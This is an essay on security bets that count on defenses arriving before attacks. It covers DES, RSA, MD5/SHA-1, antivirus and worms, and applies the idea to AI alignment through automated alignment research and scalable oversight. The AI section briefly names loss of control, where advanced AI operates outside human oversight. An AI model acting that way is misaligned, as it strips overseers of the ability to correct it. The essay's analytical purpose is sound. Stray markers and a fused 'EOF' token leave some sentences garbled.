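# Security plans that count on future defenses: the historical record and what it implies for AI alignment

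## What it means to count on a future defense

Security planners often leave a known weakness in place because they expect a countermeasure to be ready before an attack. Such a plan is a bet on a future defense, which may not have been invented yet or may not be widely deployed. A bank, for example, keeps using a cipher that computers will one day break because it trusts cryptographers to supply a stronger one first. A health ministry plans to meet an epidemic with a vaccine that no laboratory has made yet. "Attack" here includes harm that nobody intends, such as a natural epidemic.

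People have bet on future defenses in cryptography, malware, biosecurity, spam filtering and forensics for about half a century, and those bets have a track record. Several current proposals for keeping advanced AI systems safe also depend on future defenses, but they are too new to have a record of their own.

### How the bet differs from patching and from defense in depth

*Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines patching as applying a change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a capability. Usually the patch already exists, or the vendor knows how to write it. But the manual notes that a vendor may announce a flaw days, weeks or months before the fix is ready. An organization that keeps running the software in the meantime is making a small bet on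 a future defense. Larger bets differ partly in degree, because the wait is longer and it is less certain that a remedy will come at all. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* similarly contrasts software bugs, which engineers patch once they find them, with broken cryptographic foundations, which take years to replace.

Souppaya and Scarfone list four responses to a software risk: accept it, mitigate it, transfer it (by buying insurance, for instance) or avoid it by removing the software. Counting on a future defense is an unusual form of acceptance because it relies on forecasts of when the defense and the attack will come. Acceptance is ordinarily based on present facts, such as that existing controls block the attack or that the damage would be small.

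Defense in depth differs from counting on a future defense because its layers all operate at the same time. NIST's glossary entry *defense-in-depth* describes it as layering different countermeasures so that one catches the attacks another misses. A countermeasure that is still ten years away can't catch any attacks today. Planners who want protection in the meantime need a stopgap, a weaker or more expensive measure they can use until the intended defense is ready.

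Betting on a future defense can still be reasonable, because acting early has drawbacks too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) describes a dilemma for AI in which early measures against an emerging risk can prove unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting the risk altogether. Whether a particular bet was reasonable depends mostly on timing.

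### The dates that decide it

A defense passes through at least four stages. Somebody invents it, others test it and often standardize it, users deploy it, and eventually they retire the old system. An attack is first described in theory, then used in practice, and then used widely. People who say that a defense "came first" are often comparing its invention with the attack's wide use, which is the comparison that most favors the defender.

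A software flaw from the 1990s shows how far apart these dates can be. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traced three flaws through incident reports to the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for computer security problems. One was in phf, a directory-lookup program that shipped with two common web servers. Jennifer Myers published the details on 5 February 1996, and within weeks several organizations had issued advisories explaining how to fix it. The first known script to automate the attack appeared in June. Reported intrusions rose sharply in August, six months after the fix was available, and continued until November 1998. For the other two flaws, patches were also available at least a month before victims reported break-ins. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automation, more than disclosure, set off the mass attacks, and that administrators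 could have prevented almost all of the reported intrusions by installing existing fixes.

It is useful to set the defense date late, at the moment a working defense protects most of those exposed, and the attack date fairly early, at the moment an attack becomes practical for a real adversary. The deployment lag is the time between a defense becoming available and its protecting most of those exposed.

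That lag varies enormously. The CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* separates "fix ready" from "fix deployed" and notes that a vendor running its own online service can go straight from one to the other, because customers don't have to do anything. The lag is much longer in cryptography. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) says that full integration of a standardized algorithm has historically taken 10 to 20 years, since companies must build the algorithm into products, customers must buy those products, and somebody must then fit them into existing systems. Retiring the old algorithm can take even longer, and while a server still accepts it to support old clients, an attacker may be able to steer a connection back to it.

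Attack dates are harder to observe than defense dates. The CERT/CC notes that attackers have reasons to stay hidden, and Arbaugh and colleagues add that most organizations would rather not report a break-in. The first attack may therefore have come earlier than the first known one, so a history built from known attacks will make defenders look somewhat more punctual than they were. The attack date may also be a period rather than a single day. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Harvest Now Decrypt Later*, Mascelli and Rodden (2025) expect code-breaking quantum computers to arrive over a period in which systems become increasingly vulnerable, depending on the strength of their encryption.

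### Mosca's inequality and retroactive exposure

The best-known rule for comparing such dates comes from that same worry, that quantum computers will break the public-key encryption on which most internet traffic relies. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that users must move to resistant methods before large quantum computers exist, and that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time must move even sooner. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) gives the argument in its usual algebraic form. Let X be the years the data must stay confidential, Y the years that migration takes, and Z the years until a code-breaking quantum computer. Action is required when

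X + Y > Z.

Suppose a hospital must keep its patient records secret for 10 years (X = 10). It starts replacing its encryption today and needs 10 years to finish (Y = 10), the shortest time in the range that Moody and colleagues give. If the quantum computer arrives in 15 years (Z = 15), the hospital is already late, because X + Y is 20, which is more than 15.

Although the migration ends five years before the machine exists, some of the records the hospital sends during the migration will still need to be secret when the machine arrives. A record sent in year 7 has to stay secret until year 17, but anybody who copied the encrypted version off the network can read it in year 15. The same problem affects every record sent between year 5 and year 10, a window of X + Y − Z = 5 years. To avoid it, the hospital would have had to start migrating five years ago.

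Retroactive exposure is harm that a later attack does to something people protected earlier. Upgrading a system's encryption does not protect copies that somebody else already holds. Mascelli and Rodden examine the case of Bitcoin, where anyone can keep a full copy of the transaction ledger. The network's maintainers could protect its future integrity by adopting quantum-resistant methods, but the privacy of transactions already recorded would remain at risk. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who is planning for a deadline of 2029 where 2035 used to seem safe, argues that people should treat any key exchange without quantum resistance as a potential active compromise, because it is hard to be sure that every secret sent over it will stop mattering within three years.

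Many bets carry no such exposure. For example, a late spam filter doesn't make last year's spam any worse, so X is zero and the rule reduces to comparing Y with Z.

### When both dates are uncertain

Mosca's inequality treats Z as a known number, but nobody knows it. Mosca and Piani, in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, surveyed 26 experts, whose averaged answers put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28 to 49% within 10 years and 51 to 70% within 15. On these estimates, the attack is more likely than not to come within the hospital's 15 years. The advice depends on how a planner represents this uncertainty. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* reports Baradziej's comparison of four families of timing models, which disagreed because of how they represented the machine's arrival, what discount rate they used, and whether they counted the interception of encrypted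 data as a harm already happening.

The inequality also takes for granted that the replacement exists and only needs installing. In many bets the invention is itself uncertain. A simple model covers both unknowns. Suppose that in any year a working defense has a constant rate d of being invented, that the attack has a constant rate a of becoming practical, and that the two are independent. Deployment then takes L years. For the defense to be first, two things must happen. The invention has to precede the attack, which has probability d/(d + a). Then the attack has to hold off for the L years of deployment, which has probability e^(−aL). Multiplying them gives

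P(defense first) = e^(−aL) × d/(d + a).

If d = 0.2 and a = 0.1, the average wait is 5 years for the invention and 10 for the attack. The defense is in place before the attack 67% of the time with no lag, 40% with a five-year lag, and 25% with a ten-year lag.

In the five-year case, the defender loses three times in five, even though theEOF defense and the attack are both due in year 10 on average (the defense takes five years to invent and five to deploy). Comparing the averages is misleading because a few very long waits raise the average for the attack. Half the time, the attack comes before year 7.

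The formula also shows which improvements help most. Doubling the rate of invention from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the chance from 40% to 49%, while halving the lag raises it to 52%. Even if the invention were finished today, the five-year lag would limit the chance to 61%. Retroactive exposure acts as extra lag. If everything sent under the old system must stay unreadable for X years, L + X replaces L, and with X = 5 the chance drops from 40% to 25%. The rates are hypothetical, so these percentages don't describe any real case, but the form of the relationship still applies. Better research cannot raise the chance above e^(−aL), so when deployment is slow, the lag limits how much faster invention can help.

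The model leaves out a lot, and it assumes constant rates only for convenience. The survey answers imply a rate that rises over time, from roughly 3 to 7% a year over the first ten years to 8 to 11% a year over the next five. A rising rate makes early deployment safer and delay riskier.

A more serious omission is that the dates of the attack and the defense may be correlated. The same advance can bring both dates closer, as when a new technique helps both the people writing exploits and the people looking for bugs. In the extreme case, if one breakthrough makes the attack possible and leads to the invention of the defense on the same day, any delay in deployment makes the defense late. Correlation can also help, if early signs of the attack prompt people to fund and install the defense faster.

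Some defenses fail. If the first candidate has a one in four chance of failing, the 40% chance falls to 30%. The model also assumes that the race ends, which is reasonable when the opponent does not respond, such as a mathematical problem that a faster computer will solve. But an adaptive attacker observes the defense and changes the attack to get around it, so the race starts again, often with the defender's deployment lag unchanged.

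### How to score a case

Each historical bet can receive one of five scores.

| Score | What the dates must show |
|---|---|
| In time | The defense date came before the attack date, early enough that nothing recorded under the old system was still worth stealing |
| Partly in time | The defense was ready for a substantial share of the people or the harm, while an unprotected group or older data suffered |
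| Late | The attack date came first and the defense date followed |
| Never arrived | The attack date has passed, and by December 2026 no working defense protected most of those exposed |
| Still open | Neither the attack date nor the defense date has come |

Each score depends on the attack date, the defense date and, where old data matter, how many years the data had to stay secret. The other dates help explain the score, since a defense can be late because nobody had invented it or because nobody had installed it. A case also needs evidence that somebody at the time was counting on the defense. Otherwise, any later invention could be mistaken for one that people had relied on. "Partly in time" requires the most judgment, and a case can move into that category if a stopgap held.

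### Why AI alignment enters

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. It is meant to prevent outcomes such as loss of control, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute defines as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Nobody yet knows how to align systems far more capable than people. One leading proposal is automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the research on making AI safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as a chain in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next and to judge whether it is safe, with humans handing over more of the work as the agents improve. AI systems already do some of this research. In an experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment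 Failures* (2026), the AI model Claude Sonnet 5 trained a saved version of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to nearly the same alignment score as the production version.

People still have to check what such systems produce. Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem as giving accurate training feedback on tasks too complex for humans to verify directly.

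Developers who build more capable systems now, expecting these methods to mature before the systems become dangerous, are counting on a future defense. The attack date is when a misaligned system could do serious harm, and the defense date is when working methods cover most such systems. Scalable oversight has not reached the defense date. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios and no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

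## Replacing ciphers, keys and hash functions as they weaken, 1973 to 2026

Cryptographers have kept unusually good records of their bets on future defenses. Ciphers, hash functions (which produce short fingerprints of files) and RSA keys of any given length all weaken as computers get cheaper and mathematicians find better attacks. In most cases somebody had invented the replacement years before the attack, and the hard part was getting people to install it.

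### DES and the 56-bit key

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS, now NIST) asked for an encryption algorithm that government offices and companies could share. It received no suitable one until it asked again in August 1974. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, IBM then submitted a cipher from a family it had developed mainly for financial use. NBS published the design for comment, held two workshops and issued it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

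A DES key is 56 bits long, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. The simplest attack is to try them all. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University argued in June 1977 that a rich government could already afford to do so. They proposed a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys per second. Such a machine would get through every key in

2^56 ÷ 10^12 per second ≈ 72,000 seconds ≈ 20 hours,

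and on average it would find the right one in half that time. The textbook section *Breaking DES* gives their estimate of the price, $20 million in 1977 dollars.

NBS had heard this objection before it issued the standard. At a workshop in 1976, it asked participants to design a machine that could recover a DES key. NBS concluded that the threat was too remote to justify a longer key, and it made the standard subject to review every five years. DES therefore relied on a future defense, because NBS would have to notice the danger in time and have something better to offer. The agency reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993. In 1993 it said it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review, due in 1998.

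Designs for key-search machines kept improving in the meantime. By 1993 there was a plan, detailed down to the individual chip, for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Nobody is known to have built it, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a slower machine and reported spending less than a year and less than $250,000 on it. In July 1998 EFF's machine found the key to a contest message in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers.

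The group was a little lucky, because a search at 88 billion keys per second covers only about a quarter of all the keys in 56 hours and takes nearly five days on average. Six months later, EFF (1999) combined its machine with a worldwide network of volunteers' computers and found another key in under 23 hours.

| Key search | Keys per second | Time to test every key | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman's proposal, 1977 | 1 trillion | 20 hours | $20 million |
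| Chip-level design, 1993 | 2.9 trillion | 7 hours | $1 million |
| EFF's machine, 1998 | 88 billion | 9.5 days | under $250,000 |
| EFF's machine with volunteers, 1999 | 240 billion | 3.5 days | not comparable |

EFF got about 350,000 keys per second for each dollar, only seven times what Diffie and Hellman had expected in 1977. Chips had improved by far more than that in 21 years. The gap is partly because EFF spent most of its money on one-time research and design, according to a page about the project by Rambus, a chip company. But Diffie and Hellman had probably also underestimated the cost of a machine in 1977. That supports NBS's position only slightly, because if the cost of computing halves every two years, a tenfold error in the cost estimate moves the attack date by less than seven years.

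The true attack date is unknown. EFF's *Cracking DES* describes the machine as the first unclassified hardware of its kind, and an intelligence agency with a large budget could have had a classified one years earlier.

### Triple DES and AES

Researchers had described a stopgap, Triple DES, by the early 1980s, long before 1998. It encrypts a message with one DES key, decrypts the result with a second key and encrypts that with a third. If all three keys are the same, the output is ordinary DES, so new equipment could still communicate with old.

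Encrypting only twice would have added almost no security. An attacker who knows one message and its encrypted form can encrypt the message under every possible first key, decrypt the encrypted form under every possible second key, and look for a match between the results. That takes about 2^57 operations, rather than the 2^112 needed to try every pair of keys. The same attack on Triple DES takes about 2^112 operations, which would take EFF's machine nearly two quadrillion years. However, Triple DES needs three times as much computation as DES.

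NIST started an open international competition in 1997 to find a permanent replacement for DES. It chose a cipher by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen in 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001. An AES key has at least 128 bits, which gives at least 2^72 times as many possible keys as DES. AES has held up well. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher uses. The result affected no production systems.

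Retiring the old ciphers took much longer than choosing the new one. Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using DES for decades, whatever its faults, because they had invested so much in DES equipment. Banks used it for electronic transfers, as Landau notes, and it protected civilian satellite links. NIST did not withdraw the DES standard until 2005. In 2012 researchers put a tool online that could recover any DES key in about a day, and they used it against a login protocol that companies still relied on for remote access. Microsoft removed DES from the Windows login system in 2025.

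Triple DES also stayed in use longer than intended. It encrypts data in 64-bit blocks. After about 2^32 blocks under one key (about 34 gigabytes), repeated blocks become likely and reveal some of the contents. In 2016 researchers used this weakness to recover a login cookie from several hundred gigabytes of web traffic. NIST stopped approving Triple DES for new encryption at the end of 2023, 22 years after it published AES. Moody and colleagues say adopting an algorithm has historically taken 10 to 20 years, so this transition took slightly longer than usual.

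The defense was invented early enough but deployed late. Organizations that had moved to Triple DES by the mid-1990s score *in time* against private attackers, provided their older traffic was no longer worth reading by 1998. That would usually be true of a bank's payment instructions but might not be true of a diplomat's cables. Everyone still using single DES in 1998 scores *late*, as do the few who still haven't moved, since they could install a working defense. Even the early movers may have been late against intelligence agencies, but no public evidence settles this.

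### RSA keys and the forecast of 40 quadrillion years

RSA users can choose a bigger key, whereas lengthening a DES key requires redesigning the cipher. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who factors N into those primes can read messages encrypted to the key's owner and sign documents in the owner's name. Because a bigger N is always available, nobody has to invent a new defense. Users only have to forecast how long their current key size will stay secure and replace it in time.

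The earliest forecast was badly wrong. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years with the best method known. That August *Scientific American* printed a secret message protected by a slightly larger number, RSA-129, and offered $100 to anyone who could read it. In April 1994 a team with about 600 volunteers factored the number after eight months of computing.

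Rivest's arithmetic was reasonable for the method he had in mind. But mathematicians later found much faster methods, and the internet made it possible to use spare computers around the world. Within two years of the RSA-129 result, another team factored a 130-digit number in a fraction of the computing time with a newer method, the number field sieve. RSA forecasts are harder than DES forecasts because factoring gets faster through both better hardware and better mathematics, while a search for a DES key speeds up only through better hardware unless someone finds a flaw in the cipher.

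The number field sieve is still the best general method on ordinary computers. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, breaking a 1024-bit key takes about 1,200 times as much work as breaking a 768-bit key, and breaking a 2048-bit key takes about a billion times as much as a 1024-bit key. The formula is useful only for comparing key sizes, and it would be worthless if someone found a better method.

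Even when the forecasts were clear, people used keys that were too short. In March 1999 the Netscape browser shipped with a 512-bit root certificate, which it used to verify the identity of websites. A team finished factoring a 512-bit number that August, but Netscape kept the certificate until 2002. McPherrin (2026) describes recovering the certificate's secret key on a desktop computer in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers would still accept 512-bit keys if an attacker interfered with the start of a connection. Support for these keys was left over from US export rules of the 1990s.

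### The records of September 2026

Website operators did better with 1024-bit keys. NIST's schedule ended approval for new 1024-bit signatures after 2013, and browsers stopped accepting such certificates soon afterwards. At the time, the largest RSA number anyone had publicly factored had 768 bits. The record reached 829 bits in February 2020 and stayed there for six and a half years.

In September 2026, two people using AI coding agents broke the record for factoring RSA numbers, 16 days apart. On 3 September Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the computation at 13.5 years on a single graphics processor, or about $400,000 at market prices, and says the answer came three weeks after the first prompt to Cognition's agent Devin. On 19 September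 Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this run took ten days and about 30 processor-years.

Neither run used new mathematics. The agents adapted existing number field sieve software to graphics processors, then tuned and ran it. The same evaluation estimates that this made the work four to eight times faster in calendar time. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, told Scientific American that factoring RSA-260 was "certainly feasible", though "not exactly low-hanging fruit". Skilled labor had been the scarce resource, and AI made it cheaper. Key-length forecasts are usually based on computing power and algorithms, so they may not account for a drop in the cost of skilled labor.

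Under the formula, going from 862 to 1024 bits multiplies the work by about 78. Attacking a 1024-bit key would therefore cost about 78 times $400,000, or $31 million, close to the evaluation's estimate of $30 million. Diffie and Hellman's DES machine would have cost over $100 million in today's money, so a 1024-bit RSA key is now cheaper to attack than they thought DES was in 1977. But their machine could have recovered a new key every day, while the $30 million pays for a single factorization. A 2048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would still take tens of billions of times as much work as RSA-896.

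### Forging signatures without the key

Attackers can sometimes forge RSA signatures without factoring N. Multiplying the signatures of two numbers gives the signature of their product, so someone who can get a device to sign many chosen numbers may be able to combine the results into a signature on a number the device never signed. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported in September that such an attack was practical against 1024-bit keys and that it also lowered the estimated security of longer keys in some uses.

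In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, cut the computation needed to forge one signature by a factor of 3.5, from 1,380 years on a single processor core to 391 (Antipov, 2026, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*). The calculation ran on up to 300,000 cores and finished in 3.2 days, whereas the September experiment took five months. Most of the gain came from better code and organization. The attack requires the victim's device to sign about four billion numbers chosen by the attacker, which many real devices would never do. DeepMind's test used a software imitation of the device.

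A separate DeepMind paper described a way to factor 1024-bit keys in bulk. After a one-time preparation that costs about as much as breaking a single key, each further key would cost about 30 times less to break. Nobody has implemented the method yet. If it works, an attacker could afford to attack keys that would not have been worth $30 million each. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

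More surprises may follow. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) interviewed experts who had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The next day, NIST (2026) still called it urgent to re-evaluate existing projections in light of what AI can now do, and asked organizations to speed up their move to methods that also resist quantum computers.

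Website operators who had replaced their 1024-bit keys by about 2014 were *in time* for signatures, with more than a decade to spare, but only *partly in time* for secrets. A spy who recorded traffic protected by a 1024-bit encryption key in 2010 could now decrypt it for about $30 million, so anyone whose old messages are worth that much is still exposed. Owners of older devices that still sign with 1024-bit keys are *late*, or will be as soon as someone thinks the devices are worth attacking.

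### Collisions and the long decline of MD5

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Digital signature schemes sign this string instead of the whole file. A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash. Someone who can produce collisions can get a harmless file signed and then attach the signature to a harmful file with the same hash, and the signature will still be valid.

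A collision, meaning any two files with the same hash, is much easier to find than a file that matches one particular hash. MD5, which Rivest published in 1992, produces 128-bit hashes, so matching a particular hash takes about 2^128 attempts. But hashing k files gives about k²/2 pairs, each with a 1 in 2^128 chance of matching, so a collision becomes likely once k reaches roughly 2^64. Almost nobody could compute that many hashes in the 1990s. The danger was that a flaw in MD5's design would let attackers find collisions with less computation.

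In 1996, the German cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found signs of weakness in the hash function MD5. He produced a collision in its core component, though only with a starting value that the real function doesn't use, and he recommended switching to other functions. RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company that had promoted MD5, advised against using it in new applications that depended on collision resistance, but saw no urgent need to replace it in existing ones. A replacement, SHA-1, had been a US standard since 1995. People who kept MD5 were therefore betting that they could switch before someone turned Dobbertin's partial attack into a complete one.

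In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented MD5 collisions that had each taken about an hour to find on a large computer. Within two years other researchers could find one in about a minute on a laptop. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger produced a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different meaningful beginnings and then calculates endings that make the hashes match. This removed the objection that the earlier collisions were only pairs of meaningless data.

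In December 2008 Stevens and six colleagues used this method to forge a certificate that let its holder vouch for any website. They predicted the serial number and time that a company still signing with MD5 would put in an ordinary website certificate, then used a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 game consoles to prepare a second certificate with the same hash. When they bought the ordinary certificate, the company's signature on it was also valid on the second one. They had backdated the second certificate so that it would be useless to criminals, and the company stopped using MD5 within hours of the announcement.

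A malicious attack using the same idea came to light in 2012. Flame, a program that spied on computers mainly in the Middle East, spread by posing as a Windows update, with a forged certificate that made its files look like genuine Microsoft software. One Microsoft licensing service had kept signing with MD5 for more than three years after the 2008 demonstration. Stevens examined the certificate and found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the chosen-prefix attack, so they had cryptanalysts of their own. The certificate dated from 2010, two years before anyone outside noticed. MD5 was still in use in 2024, when researchers exploited its weakness to break RADIUS, a protocol that many companies and internet providers rely on to control access to their networks.

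The replacement for MD5 existed before Dobbertin's warning, so the failure was entirely in deploying it. Scoring the people who did migrate is harder than it was for DES. A bank that stopped using DES protected its own messages whatever other banks did, but a website that moved its certificate from MD5 to SHA-1 gained little, because an attacker with a forged MD5 certificate could still impersonate it to any browser that accepted MD5. Website owners were therefore *late*, whether or not they had migrated, until the certificate companies stopped signing with MD5 and the browsers stopped accepting it. Only those who controlled both ends of a system, such as a company checking its own files, could be *in time* by acting alone.

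### SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3

SHA-1 has 160-bit hashes, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 attempts. In February 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed how to find one in about 2^69, and Wang's group soon improved that to about 2^63. This was still too much computation to carry out, but it was a clear warning. A replacement was again ready, since NIST had published the SHA-2 family in 2002. NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 by the end of 2010 and later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

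In 2012 the security writer Bruce Schneier published an estimate that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $2.8 million that year, $700,000 by 2015 and $173,000 by 2018, a price he considered affordable for organized crime. Browser makers considered estimates like this when they set dates for phasing out SHA-1 certificates. Certificate companies stopped issuing them at the start of 2016, and Chrome and Firefox began rejecting them in late January 2017. On 23 February 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first SHA-1 collision, two different PDF documents with the same hash, which had taken about nine quintillion SHA-1 operations to find.

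The margin against a public attack was larger than four weeks, because forging a certificate takes a chosen-prefix collision, and nobody published one for SHA-1 until January 2020. After 2008, certificate companies had also started putting unpredictable serial numbers in their certificates as a stopgap, so an attacker could no longer know in advance what the company would sign. But a government could have paid $2.8 million in 2012, and Flame's makers had already shown that they were ahead of the published research. The web therefore scores *in time*, but only against known attackers.

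Other users of SHA-1 were late to replace it. Soon after the announcement, somebody added the two PDFs to the source-code repository of the browser engine WebKit, and the repository's software, which relied on SHA-1 to tell files apart, stopped working properly. Git, the most popular tool of this kind, adopted a modified SHA-1 as a stopgap within months; it detects files made with the known attack. In December 2022 NIST gave federal agencies until the end of 2030, nearly 26 years after the 2005 attack, to stop using SHA-1 altogether.

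The web replaced SHA-1 before the attack mainly because a handful of browser makers could force everyone else to switch. Website owners had little reason to hurry until they learned that visitors would see a warning page. Git's developers had no similar way to force changes to the many programs and repositories that depended on SHA-1 hashes.

The attacks of 2004 and 2005 also made cryptographers fear that SHA-2, whose design resembles SHA-1's, might be broken next. NIST therefore announced a competition for an unrelated design in 2007, received 64 entries, chose Keccak in 2012 and published it as SHA-3 in 2015. By then most cryptographers had grown more confident in SHA-2, and nobody has found a practical attack on it since. The competition took modest effort and provided a replacement in case SHA-2 fails, though some critics considered it wasteful.

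Going by the dates, SHA-3 was invented before it was needed, but its score is *still open* because SHA-2 is unbroken and most systems still use it. If somebody broke SHA-2 tomorrow, SHA-3 would be ready to replace it, and many software libraries already include it. People would still have to reissue certificates, update devices and wait for the slowest users, as they did with MD5 and SHA-1.

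## Antivirus software, worms and the race to patch, 1984 to 2026

Virus writers can change their programs as soon as they see a new defense, whereas people attacking a cipher can't change its mathematics, which is why a good cipher can hold for decades. In 1984 Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study computer viruses, proved that no scanner could end this contest, because none can tell every virus from every harmless program.

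### Cohen's proof

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, asked whether a checking program could examine any other program and always decide correctly whether it was a virus. The proof assumes that such a checker exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a checker D is always right.
2. Write a program P that contains a copy of D and runs it on P itself.
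3. If D answers "virus", P infects nothing. P is then not a virus, so D was wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs. P is then a virus, so D was wrong again.

The proof does not rule out a checker that catches every virus but also raises false alarms. A program that flagged every file on the computer would never miss a virus, but it would be useless. Cohen therefore suggested looking for rare and suspicious activity, and accepting some misses and some false alarms. Watching what programs do is no more exact than reading their code, because some legitimate programs behave like viruses, such as a compiler that compiles a new version of itself.

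Cohen also pointed out that although someone can write a scanner to detect any given virus, someone else can write a virus to evade any given scanner. For example, if a scanner looks for a fixed marker in the first line of a program, the virus writer only has to change the marker. Cohen sketched a virus that inserts random, useless statements each time it copies itself, so that no two copies look alike.

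After 1984, nobody had good reason to wait for a final antivirus program. Vendors and their customers bet instead that a cure for each new virus would arrive before the virus spread far.

### Signature scanning

For most of the 1980s and 1990s, antivirus scanners detected a virus by its signature, a short sequence of bytes that appears in every copy of the virus and almost never in legitimate software. They searched each file for the signatures on their list.

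A vendor can't add a new virus to its list until the virus has infected somebody's computer. The victim or a suspicious colleague sends the vendor a sample. An analyst then picks out a signature, the vendor distributes it, and customers install the update. According to Enterprise Systems Journal's *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (1999), preparing and distributing a fix by hand took days. That was fast enough while viruses traveled on floppy disks, because they usually took months to spread around the world.

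Users were slower to install updates. *Beyond Virtual Vaccinations* (Christensen, 1999) reported that people were creating 10 to 15 new viruses a day, and quoted Steve White of IBM as saying that many customers used antivirus software more than a year out of date. At that rate, a year-old scanner would have lacked signatures for about 3,700 to 5,500 viruses.

Signature scanning counts as *partly in time*. It protected people who kept it up to date if a virus reached them late, but it could not protect the first victims.

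### IBM's digital immune system

IBM's researchers saw early on that the internet would make viruses spread faster than human analysts could work. According to Bussa's *The Future of Fighting Viruses*, David Chess of IBM proposed in 1991 that every workstation have an automatic "immune system" to recognize new viruses, extract their signatures and report them to a central clearinghouse. White told Christensen that the eventual aim was to spread a cure around the world faster than the virus.

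The system worked in five steps:

1. Software on a customer's computer noticed a suspicious change in a file, or code resembling that of known viruses, and sent a sample to the company's administrator.
2. The administrator's machine forwarded the sample to a central laboratory. Administrators who worried about confidential documents could inspect it first.
3. A computer in the laboratory ran the sample among decoy programs, to tempt the virus into infecting them.
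4. Other software compared the decoys before and after infection, worked out how the virus attached itself, and chose a signature that was unlikely to match any innocent program.
5. The laboratory tested the cure on the infected decoys and sent it back to the customer, and then to everyone else.

IBM said the laboratory typically needed less than five minutes to produce a cure. The weakest part was detecting the virus. In 1997 IBM put its detection rate at about 99% for new viruses that infected program files, but only 65% for macro viruses, which travel inside documents.

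The schedule slipped by several years. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* (1994), Kephart expected the technology to enter IBM's antivirus product within a year or two. IBM instead licensed it in May 1999 to the antivirus company Symantec, which announced the first commercial version in October 2000.

By then the attack the researchers had feared had already happened. In March 1999 Melissa, a macro virus, began mailing itself to the first 50 people in each victim's address book. It spread around the world within days, about as fast as the warnings did, and hundreds of organizations had to shut off their internet connections. Judged by its own goal, the immune system scores *late*. Chess and Kephart had correctly predicted years in advance how viruses would change, and they had a working prototype, but they were too optimistic about how long it would take to turn a prototype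 into a product.

### Code Red and Slammer

The next attacks were worms, which spread from computer to computer without anyone opening a file. A worm had already disabled many of the machines on the early internet in November 1988.

The Code Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. According to Moore, Shannon and Brown's *Code-Red*, the security company eEye disclosed the flaw on 18 June 2001 and Microsoft released a patch on 26 June. The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and spread slowly, because a programming mistake made every copy probe the same list of addresses. On 19 July somebody released a version without the mistake, and it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours.

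Many of those computers belonged to homes and small businesses. Web servers normally stay on all night, but the number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Moore and colleagues suspected that the computers being switched off were office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server, and so had no reason to look for a patch.

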